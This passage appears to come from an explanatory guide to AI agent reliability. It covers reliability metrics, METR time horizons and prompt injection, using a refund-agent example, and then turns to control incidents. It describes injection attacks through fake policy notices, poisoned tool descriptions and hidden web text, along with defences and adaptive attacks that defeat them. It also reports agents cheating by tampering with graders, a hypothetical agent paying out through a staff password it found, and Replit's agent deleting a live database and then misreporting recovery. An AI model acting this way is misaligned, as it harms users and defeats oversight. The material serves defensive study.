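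The least realistic assumption is that agents never repair errors. If an agent catches and repairs 90% of its errors, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of finishing 100 steps with no unrepaired error is $0.999^{100}$, or about 0.90. The second lookup of the order in the kettle run is a check that can catch such errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the research organisation METR, attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

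An agent can repair an error only if a verifier or some other sign shows that something is wrong, and it can't undo every action. If five of the 100 steps are payments or messages to customers whose errors the agent can't repair, the success rate falls from 90% to 86%. The same 1% error rate per step can therefore lead to very different results on long tasks, so developers have to measure those results directly.

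### One task, many attempts

Repeated runs raise a separate problem, since the same agent can succeed at a task on Monday and fail at it on Tuesday. Researchers use two measures with confusingly similar names. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts that are independent,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

Pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^$k$ is the chance that all $k$ succeed. A benchmark averages either measure over its tasks.

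A steady agent and an erratic agent can both have an accuracy of 80%. The steady agent solves the same eight out of ten tasks on every run and always fails the other two, while the erratic agent solves each task on 80% of runs.

| | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Erratic agent | 0.80 | 0.9997 | 0.33 |

If each customer's claim gets one attempt, both agents make the same number of mistakes, but the shop can do more about the steady agent's. If that agent always fails on partial refunds, staff can handle those and leave the rest to it. With the erratic agent, any claim might be the one in five that goes wrong, and two customers with identical claims may get different answers.

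However, the erratic agent gains more from extra attempts. If the harness has the agent propose a decision five times and acts on the most common answer, that answer will be right 94% of the time, assuming each decision is a yes or no. Voting doesn't help the steady agent. A coding agent with a reliable test suite can do even better by retrying until the tests pass, so pass@k is a reasonable measure there. It would be a poor measure for an agent that pays refunds, because one correct payment doesn't cancel four wrong ones.

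Real agents fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, its accuracy would be 50% and its pass^5 would be 34%. An agent with a 50% chance of solving every task would have a pass^5 of only 3%.

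### Twelve measures

Accuracy and pass^k don't measure how an agent reacts to a typo, whether it recognises its own failures, or how much damage it does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four groups, drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defines twelve metrics.

| Group | Metric | What it compares or counts |
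|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across repeated runs |
| | Trajectory, by type | How often each kind of action occurs in each run |
| | Trajectory, by order | The sequence of actions in each run |
| | Resources | Variation in cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change |
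| | Prompts | Accuracy when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Average confidence against the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Squared gap between confidence and outcome, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm severity | How bad the violations are when they occur |

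The formula for outcome consistency over $T$ tasks is

$$C_{\text{out}}=1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t)$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task $t$. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does a task that fails in all five. Four successes out of five score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The steady agent would therefore score 1. The erratic agent would average about 0.49 over five runs, above 0.36, because in some tasks it would happen to succeed every time. Even an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.20, so a low score means less consistency than it may appear to.

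Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that states 80% confidence in every claim and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shop choose which claims to send to staff. An agent with good discrimination usually gives correct claims higher confidence than wrong ones, so the shop could send the lowest-ranked claims to staff even if the stated percentages were wrong.

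Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and the Brier score into one overall figure but report safety separately, because averaging would hide rare disasters. Their safety score can also hide severe violations, because it multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity and subtracts the result from 1. Minor violations (severity 0.25) in 10% of tasks and the most severe kind (severity 1) in 2.5% of tasks both give 0.975. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic, and adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for agents that act on outside systems or keep memory.

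### How fifteen models did

The experiments tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. In one, τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. A simulated customer asks for something like a refund or an earlier flight, and the agent has database tools and a set of company rules. A task counts as solved only if the final state of the database matches the correct one. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 verified ones.

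GAIA tests general assistants on questions that take several steps, such as finding a fact on a website and combining it with a figure from a spreadsheet. People find these questions simple and typically answer more than 90% correctly. An answer must match the expected one, apart from formatting. The experiments used 165 GAIA questions at three levels of difficulty.

Each model attempted each task five times. Rabanser and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and changed the format of dates, field names and tool responses. They injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the trajectory for violations and errors.

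Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The results differed considerably between groups.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, and agents often failed to repeat a success on the same task. The final paper corrects an error in how the preprint calculated this metric, so percentages quoted from the preprint are unreliable. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task. Some models were more consistent on the hardest GAIA questions, probably because they failed those questions every time.

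Most models handled tool failures and format changes well but were more sensitive to rewording. When requests were phrased differently, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misread request on τ-bench still leads to one of a few valid sequences of tool calls, whereas on GAIA it can start a completely different web search.

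The result for tool failures may be too favourable. According to the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If so, only about a tenth of the injected faults reached the agent, affecting 2% of its calls, and an agent could score near the maximum without handling many faults.

Calibration has clearly improved, especially in Claude models, though every model was still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Even on τ-bench, discarding the answers with the lowest confidence helped most models no more than discarding answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could identify their own failures there, and only modestly well. With most of these models, a shop would therefore have gained little by sending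 only the uncertain claims to staff.

The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The severity finding depends partly on the scale, because the judge's instructions class scores of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high severity, with exposed personal data as an example, but the metric counts them as medium and gives them half weight.

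Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each benchmark, and earlier comparisons of harnesses suggest that another might have changed the results considerably. With 26 tasks, each task is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token, to zero wherever they could. This makes runs more alike than they would be in many working systems. Reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran with their defaults, which complicates the paper's finding that they are generally more reliable.

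They also argue that these metrics could have given early warning of failures such as Replit's coding agent deleting a live database. This is plausible, but the argument rests on matching known incidents to metrics afterwards, and nobody ran the tests on those systems before they failed. The tests also leave out deliberate attacks.

### Would a perfect model make this unnecessary?

Unless they are always right, two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that enough capability would bring reliability if it made an agent perfectly accurate, because an agent that is always right is also consistent and can be certain every time without being overconfident. But they reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

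The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because the possible gap between accuracy and pass^5 shrinks before accuracy reaches 100%. For an agent with accuracy $a$, pass^5 must lie between $a^5$ and $a$. That range is 33% to 80% at 80% accuracy but only 95% to 99% at 99% accuracy, so an agent that accurate can't be very inconsistent.

High accuracy doesn't limit how bad the remaining failures are. In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents working alone where the stakes are high would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate problem. A shop handling 10,000 claims a month would make 100 wrong decisions a month at 99% accuracy, ten at 99.9%, and one every ten months at 99.999%. The researchers expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the previous one, and they doubt that agents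 based on language models are on course to reach the accuracy needed. They acknowledge that this judgement could be wrong.

The reliability a system needs also depends on whether someone checks its output. A refund agent that drafts decisions for staff to review could be useful at 90% reliability, but the same agent would be a liability if it paid customers directly.

### Measuring agents in human hours

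Time horizons address how well agents do on long tasks, without assuming anything about individual steps. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and pays experienced professionals to attempt them. For most tasks, the difficulty is the average time of the people who succeeded. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

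$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The constant $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. It doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for that long, and an agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, so the horizon doesn't apply to someone who already knows the project. It also doesn't apply to kinds of work other than those tested.

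The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans add equal difficulty for AI. His analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The finding also suggests that horizons between 2 and 30 minutes are imprecise, because a small change in a model's ability can change its horizon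 substantially.

### Do agents have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with task length. Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

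$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on a one-day task succeeds a quarter of the time on a two-day task. The compounding-error argument gives the same relationship if a task consists of many equal parts, each with the same independent chance of failure, and one failure makes the whole task fail.

Because the curve has only one adjustable number, the model predicts that every agent's 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, this gives 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord reasonably considered close enough, given the noise in the data.

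The prediction was far too high for Claude Opus 4.5. METR first estimated the model's 50% horizon at 289 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes.

Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that allows the failure rate to change with length. It uses the Weibull distribution, which adds one constant, $k$:

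$$S(t)=2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

The failure rate is constant when $k=1$ and falls as the task goes on when $k$ is below 1. Every AI model in the analysis had a $k$ below 1, mostly around 0.6, and the value for humans was about 0.37. The table compares the predictions for the 80% horizon, in minutes.

| Model | 50% horizon | Constant rate | Falling rate, $k=0.6$ | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
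| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 19 | 9 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 93 | 44 | 27 |

Assuming a falling rate gives a better prediction for Opus 4.5, though still well off, and a slightly worse one for Sonnet. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower $k$, closer to the human value, which would have explained the gap, but the estimate was close to that of other models. He calls this puzzling and suspects noise. METR's 80% horizons can't settle the matter because they are also derived from a fitted curve, not measured directly.

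The difference between people and agents is larger than Ord's first article suggests. People in METR's tests succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord writes that a constant failure rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but his own squaring rule gives 0.4%. A Weibull curve with the human value of $k$ gives 22%, which is consistent with the test results. An agent with the same 50% horizon and $k=0.6$ would succeed 9% of the time.

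Ord raised the possibility that people recover from mistakes better, but a falling failure rate can also appear without any recovery. In his first article, he pointed out that pooling people of different ability produces the same pattern, because those still succeeding at long tasks are the more able ones. Pooling tasks of different difficulty would do the same for agents, and GPT-5's results suggest that this matters, since it always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third. The data also compare short tasks with long ones without recording when in a run the agent failed, so they can't show whether agents become more dependable as they work.

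The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, its 99% horizon is about four minutes under a constant failure rate and 15 seconds under a Weibull curve with $k=0.6$. Ord reports that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull but can give a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He concludes that nobody knows what length of task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

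### At the edge of the scale

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few that it couldn't do. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts that model's horizon at roughly 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

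Cheating adds to the uncertainty. An agent sometimes gets credit for a task without doing the work, for example by tampering with the grading program. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and people review the suspicious ones and can change their scores. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, with four honest successes, three failures and three cases of cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR drops those runs, and 70% if they count as successes. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore shorter than eight hours under the first rule and longer under the other two. METR's June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol varied with the way it scored cheating, and METR didn't consider them robust.

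METR has since extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes capabilities as rising fast and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on judgement than on coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

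Performance at work may also grow more slowly than performance on test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 post on Ramez Naam's site, uses figures from OpenAI's internal work. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. This is a reason to doubt the extrapolations, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because OpenAI's tasks are different.

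Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites METR's own list of ways its original tasks differ from real work. Two of these differences matter particularly for a refund agent. A program scores every task automatically, and very few tasks are "punishing", so a single mistake seldom does the lasting damage that a wrong payment often does.

A person takes perhaps ten minutes to decide one of the refund agent's claims, and the shop needs nearly all of the agent's decisions to be right. A 50% horizon of 16 hours is poor evidence of that reliability, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. The shop has thousands of short tasks in its own records. If the agent decides 3,000 randomly chosen past claims without a mistake, the shop can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate on similar claims is below 0.1%. With one mistake, the shop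 would need about 4,700 claims for the same confidence.

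## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

A customer asks to return a toaster to Halden Home after 40 days, although the seller allows only 14. She ends her message with a fake notice from the shop saying that her order qualifies for a refund without a date check. The harness puts the whole message into the context, next to the shop's instructions and the seller's policy page. If the model treats the fake notice as a rule, the agent pays an invalid claim. This is prompt injection, in which the model treats text it reads as an instruction even though nobody with authority gave it.

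### One stream of text

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models can't reliably weigh instructions by where they came from, because everything ends up in one sequence of tokens. He coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so the database never treats the contents as a command. A language model doesn't allow this separation, because it receives instructions and all other text through a single input, its context.

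Harnesses label the parts of the context as system instructions, user messages or tool results, and developers train models to give the system instructions priority. But the labels are tokens too, and in the loop equations the probability of the next action depends on everything in $c_t$. Training can make a planted sentence unlikely to cause a refund, but it can't guarantee a probability of zero. Constrained decoding can't prevent the toaster refund either, because it only rules out malformed calls and the refund call is well-formed.

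Retrieval brings more text from outsiders into the context, and tools increase the damage that text can do. If a chatbot without tools followed the customer's sentence, it would give her a wrong answer, but the refund agent would send her the money.

### Injection, jailbreaks, lies and mistakes

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to turn the system against its user's intentions, from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get around the intentions of the model's designer. An agent can also issue a wrong refund without either kind of attack, because it read false information or made a mistake of its own.

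| Problem | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A sentence posing as shop policy waives the date check |
| Jailbreak | A customer persuades the support chat to explain how to make a weapon |
| False information | A customer claims that an intact kettle arrived cracked |
| The agent's own mistake | The agent reads Halden Outdoor's page instead of Halden Home's |

The toaster customer doesn't quite fit the definition, because she is both the user and the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions a "direct" injection, and an attempt hidden in third-party content an "indirect" one. The shop needs to guard against both, since neither customers nor sellers have authority over its refund rules.

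Injection can also be hard to distinguish from false information. The false statement "this seller accepts returns for 60 days" leads to the same refund as the instruction "skip the date check", but a filter that looks only for commands could miss the false statement.

### Four ways in

The most direct route for hidden instructions is a message or web page that the agent reads during its task. Nasr and colleagues cite *Not what you've signed up for*, a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues, as early research on compromising real applications through indirect prompt injection.

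An attacker can also plant text in a document store and wait for an agent to retrieve it. For example, if the shop's forty outside sellers supplied their own pages on returns, a dishonest seller could include an instruction to refuse every claim. The search tool would then retrieve that page whenever a customer asked about the seller's goods. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic points out that one planted text in a public page or shared document can compromise any agent that processes it.

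Poisoned memory lasts longer than a poisoned message. If the agent stored the toaster customer's sentence, it could mislead later runs, like the false promise of free postage. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. The attacks included some on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and some that used poisoned memory.

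Attackers can also hide instructions in tool descriptions, because the harness puts those into the context too. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by Invariant Labs. An MCP server offered a harmless-looking tool for random facts, then changed the tool's description. The new description led the agent to send the user's message history to the attacker through a separate, legitimate WhatsApp tool. The attack did not require the user to approve the rogue tool, because the agent only had to read the tool's description.

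### Three conditions for stealing data

According to Willison, an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

1. access to private data,
2. exposure to untrusted content,
3. a way to send data out.

Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a vulnerability in Google's programming tool Antigravity. PromptArmor showed that a web page with instructions hidden in one-pixel type could make the tool collect passwords and code from the user's files. The tool then sent them out by opening a malicious site in its browser. This was a demonstration, so it doesn't show that anyone lost data this way.

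Removing any one of the three would prevent this kind of theft, but only if the removal is complete. The refund agent can't avoid untrusted content, because its job is to read messages from strangers.

Willison lists 17 cases in products and tools from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, mostly by blocking the route through which data could leave. But an agent can also leak data by loading an image or offering a link to click. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that an injection can make an agent with permission to send email send sensitive data in a plausible message. The refund agent is exposed to this because it has to write to customers, and a customer may be the attacker.

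Limiting private data is more practical for the shop. If the order lookup returns only the logged-in customer's orders, the toaster customer can extract only her own records.

That protects the other customers' data but not the shop's money. The toaster customer wants the refund, and she doesn't need any private data to get it. Untrusted content and one powerful tool are enough to cause a harmful action.

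### Attackers who adapt

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a test of prompt injection with 97 tasks and 629 security cases. The agent works in simulated versions of an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that each case pairs an ordinary task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where the agent would normally find outside text, such as in the body of an email. Code then checks the state of the simulated system, for example whether money has moved.

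Researchers measure how many tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, and how many attacks succeed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some planted texts overwrite information the task needs, such as the contents of a bill the agent has to pay. An agent that resists the injection still fails that task, so the completion rate under attack can be misleadingly low.

Testing against a fixed set of attacks can also make a defence look much better than it is. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, two of them aimed mainly at jailbreaks, with attackers that adapted to each one. Their automated attackers repeatedly proposed texts, scored the results and used the best texts to write new versions. In the original evaluations, attackers had success rates near zero against most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most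 of the 12.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Also uses a separate model | 71% |
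| MELON | Reruns the agent with a harmless request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The first three defences had let through as few as 1% or 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. People were even better than the automated search at finding attacks. The more than 500 participants in a competition collectively broke every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search broke 69%.

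These attackers had a lot of computing power, and those attacking detectors also received the detectors' confidence scores. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection if they keep trying. This argument applies less to the refund agent, since a customer can reword her claim every day and easily tell whether it worked.

### Attack rates in 2026

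Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports results with and without safeguards. Probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Auto mode combines these probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The figures below are for the model with extended reasoning.

| Test | Safeguards | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
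| Coding | None | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding | Probes | 200 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | None | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Probes | 200 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | None | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browser | Auto mode | 10 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In the coding test without safeguards, only one in 180 attempts succeeded, yet the attacker broke 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent 0.56% chance, 200 attempts at each scenario would have broken about 27, so the successes were concentrated in a few weak scenarios. An attacker who finds one of these can succeed far more often than once in 180 attempts.

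The zero in the browser test is encouraging, but with 129 scenarios it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios. The attacker in the coding test had optimised its methods against earlier models, so the test was less demanding than one with an attacker trained against Opus 5 itself. These are also the company's own tests of its own model.

The security company Gray Swan provides a benchmark that several developers use. Based on 1,130 of its attacks, Anthropic estimates that an attacker would succeed against Opus 5, with safeguards off, 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. OpenAI reports 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards on. The results aren't comparable, because OpenAI used a different set of 1,810 attacks. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's system card and 27.0% in OpenAI's.

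### Training the model to resist

Both companies' models have improved quickly. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. On the company's internal test of indirect injections, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier model.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it better at resisting them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, and a small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three new attacks. In the worst case, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, compared with 11 against the other. The sample is small and includes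 only tasks that simple attacks had already broken, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

This is probably because the tools mostly reworded a few tricks, so the larger collection contained more copies rather than more kinds of attack. The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded against PIPETTE-trained agents in fewer than 0.5% of attempts on AgentDojo. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks.

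A defence also has to let the agent do its job. Filters such as PromptGuard discard a suspicious document, including any information in it that the task needs. Under one attack, the agent protected by PromptGuard completed 16% of its tasks. The PIPETTE-trained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of tasks without an attack, slightly more than the original model's 62%. If the refund agent rejected every message that resembled an instruction, it would turn away many honest customers, because requests like "please refund my card" are also instructions.

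### CaMeL

Another approach is to limit what untrusted text can influence, even if it fools a model. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, does this by having a model write the plan before any model reads the outside text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads only the trusted request and writes a short program that fixes the possible steps.
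2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, a "quarantined" model extracts it. This model can't call tools.
4. The interpreter stores each extracted value with tags that record its source and who may read it. The privileged model doesn't receive the value.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or blocks the call.

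For the toaster claim, the program might look like this:

```python
claim = quarantined_read(message, ["order_id", "reason"])
order = look_up_order(claim.order_id)
if order.days_since_delivery <= return_period(order.seller):
    issue_refund(order.order_id, order.price)
else:
    write_to_customer("The return period has ended.")
```

The customer's sentence can't remove the date check, because the privileged model wrote the check without reading her message. Her text could still make the quarantined model return a different order number. A policy could block that by requiring the order to belong to the person who sent the message.

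CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it would fail here if the shop used the customer's message as the request. The shop would have to write its own request, such as "handle this claim under the seller's policy", and treat the customer's message only as data.

False data remains a weakness. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested text that contains no instructions but imitates the marks between pieces of data to make the model extract the wrong value. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence and 25.0% of the time against CaMeL without its data policies. A newer version of PromptGuard flagged none of the 108 texts, although it caught about a third of ordinary injections. The policies are therefore essential to CaMeL's design, but even they can't verify a customer's claim that a kettle is cracked.

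The main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. CaMeL cut successful attacks from 30.66% to zero, but it also cut the share of tasks completed from 63.54% to 29.97% when there was no attack, and from 48.27% to 33.39% during attacks.

CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because the privileged model has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the model needs a full description of each tool's output format to work reasonably well, and that AgentDojo doesn't supply these descriptions by default. According to the paper, writing them is a modest, one-time job for the developer. Testing CaMeL without them would understate how well it can perform.

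The plan also can't respond freely to surprises, which is harder to fix. If the lookup returns "no such order", CaMeL's program can search by email address only if the privileged model included that branch. CaMeL is therefore closer to a workflow that a model writes for each request than to an agent.

Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about sequences of actions, such as "every refund must eventually lead to a message to the customer". If the plan breaks a rule, the privileged model receives an example of the violation and can revise the plan. But the check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

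### Is the problem still unsolved?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its optimism on a browser test in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. The model itself has also improved greatly. Without safeguards, attacks in the same test succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. At the 0.2% rate from the Gray Swan benchmark, a shop that received 100 planted messages a month, each from a different attacker, could expect one success every five months. That may be an acceptable loss if each success leads to a £42 refund.

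OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* called it "far from a solved problem" at the launch of the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest distrusting near-zero rates until strong attackers have tried to break the system, and the live bug bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when Anthropic published its card. Willison objects more basically to products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security, where attackers can repeat whatever gets through.

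Prompt injection remains unsolved if a solution must guarantee protection. Training has made successful attacks much rarer, but none of the results above shows that a determined attacker will fail. CaMeL protects the agent's plan more firmly, but agents using it complete considerably fewer tasks. The remaining risk may already be tolerable for an agent that has little to steal and makes only small payments, but it isn't for one that can empty a bank account.

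The refund agent's harness can check the seller's return period before paying, without relying on a model. The toaster customer's claim would then fail however she worded it.

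## Guardrails and failures on live computer systems

The refund agent can make a payment it shouldn't for three reasons. It may have made a mistake, such as writing order 4471 instead of 4417. An attacker may have planted an instruction in something it read. Or it may have gone outside its task without anyone asking it to. For example, if the payment tool is down, the agent might take a staff password from the notes on an old order, log in to the shop's accounts system and pay the customer from there. This is an uninstructed action even if the shop owed the customer the money.

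The repair depends on the cause. Code that matches the order number to the customer's account would catch the wrong order, and a check of the return period would stop the toaster customer's attack. Neither check would affect the payment from the accounts system, which doesn't go through the refund tool.

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a definition of this last kind of failure and ten voluntary practices for handling it. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards can be explicit or implicit, and are meant to define the agent's task or maintain human oversight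 of it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A near-miss is an event that didn't become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Under this definition, the payment from the accounts system is a control incident. If the accounts system had rejected the password, the attempt would have been a near-miss. The wrong order number is neither, because the agent was trying to do what the shop had told it to. The toaster refund doesn't count either, because the instruction came from an attacker.

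In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga calls that exclusion a blind spot for companies that might become victims. A victim does suffer the same loss whatever the cause. But separate counts are useful to developers, because better resistance to injected text won't stop an agent that goes too far on its own.

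### A deleted database

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Although he had declared a freeze on changes, the agent ran a command that deleted the project's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

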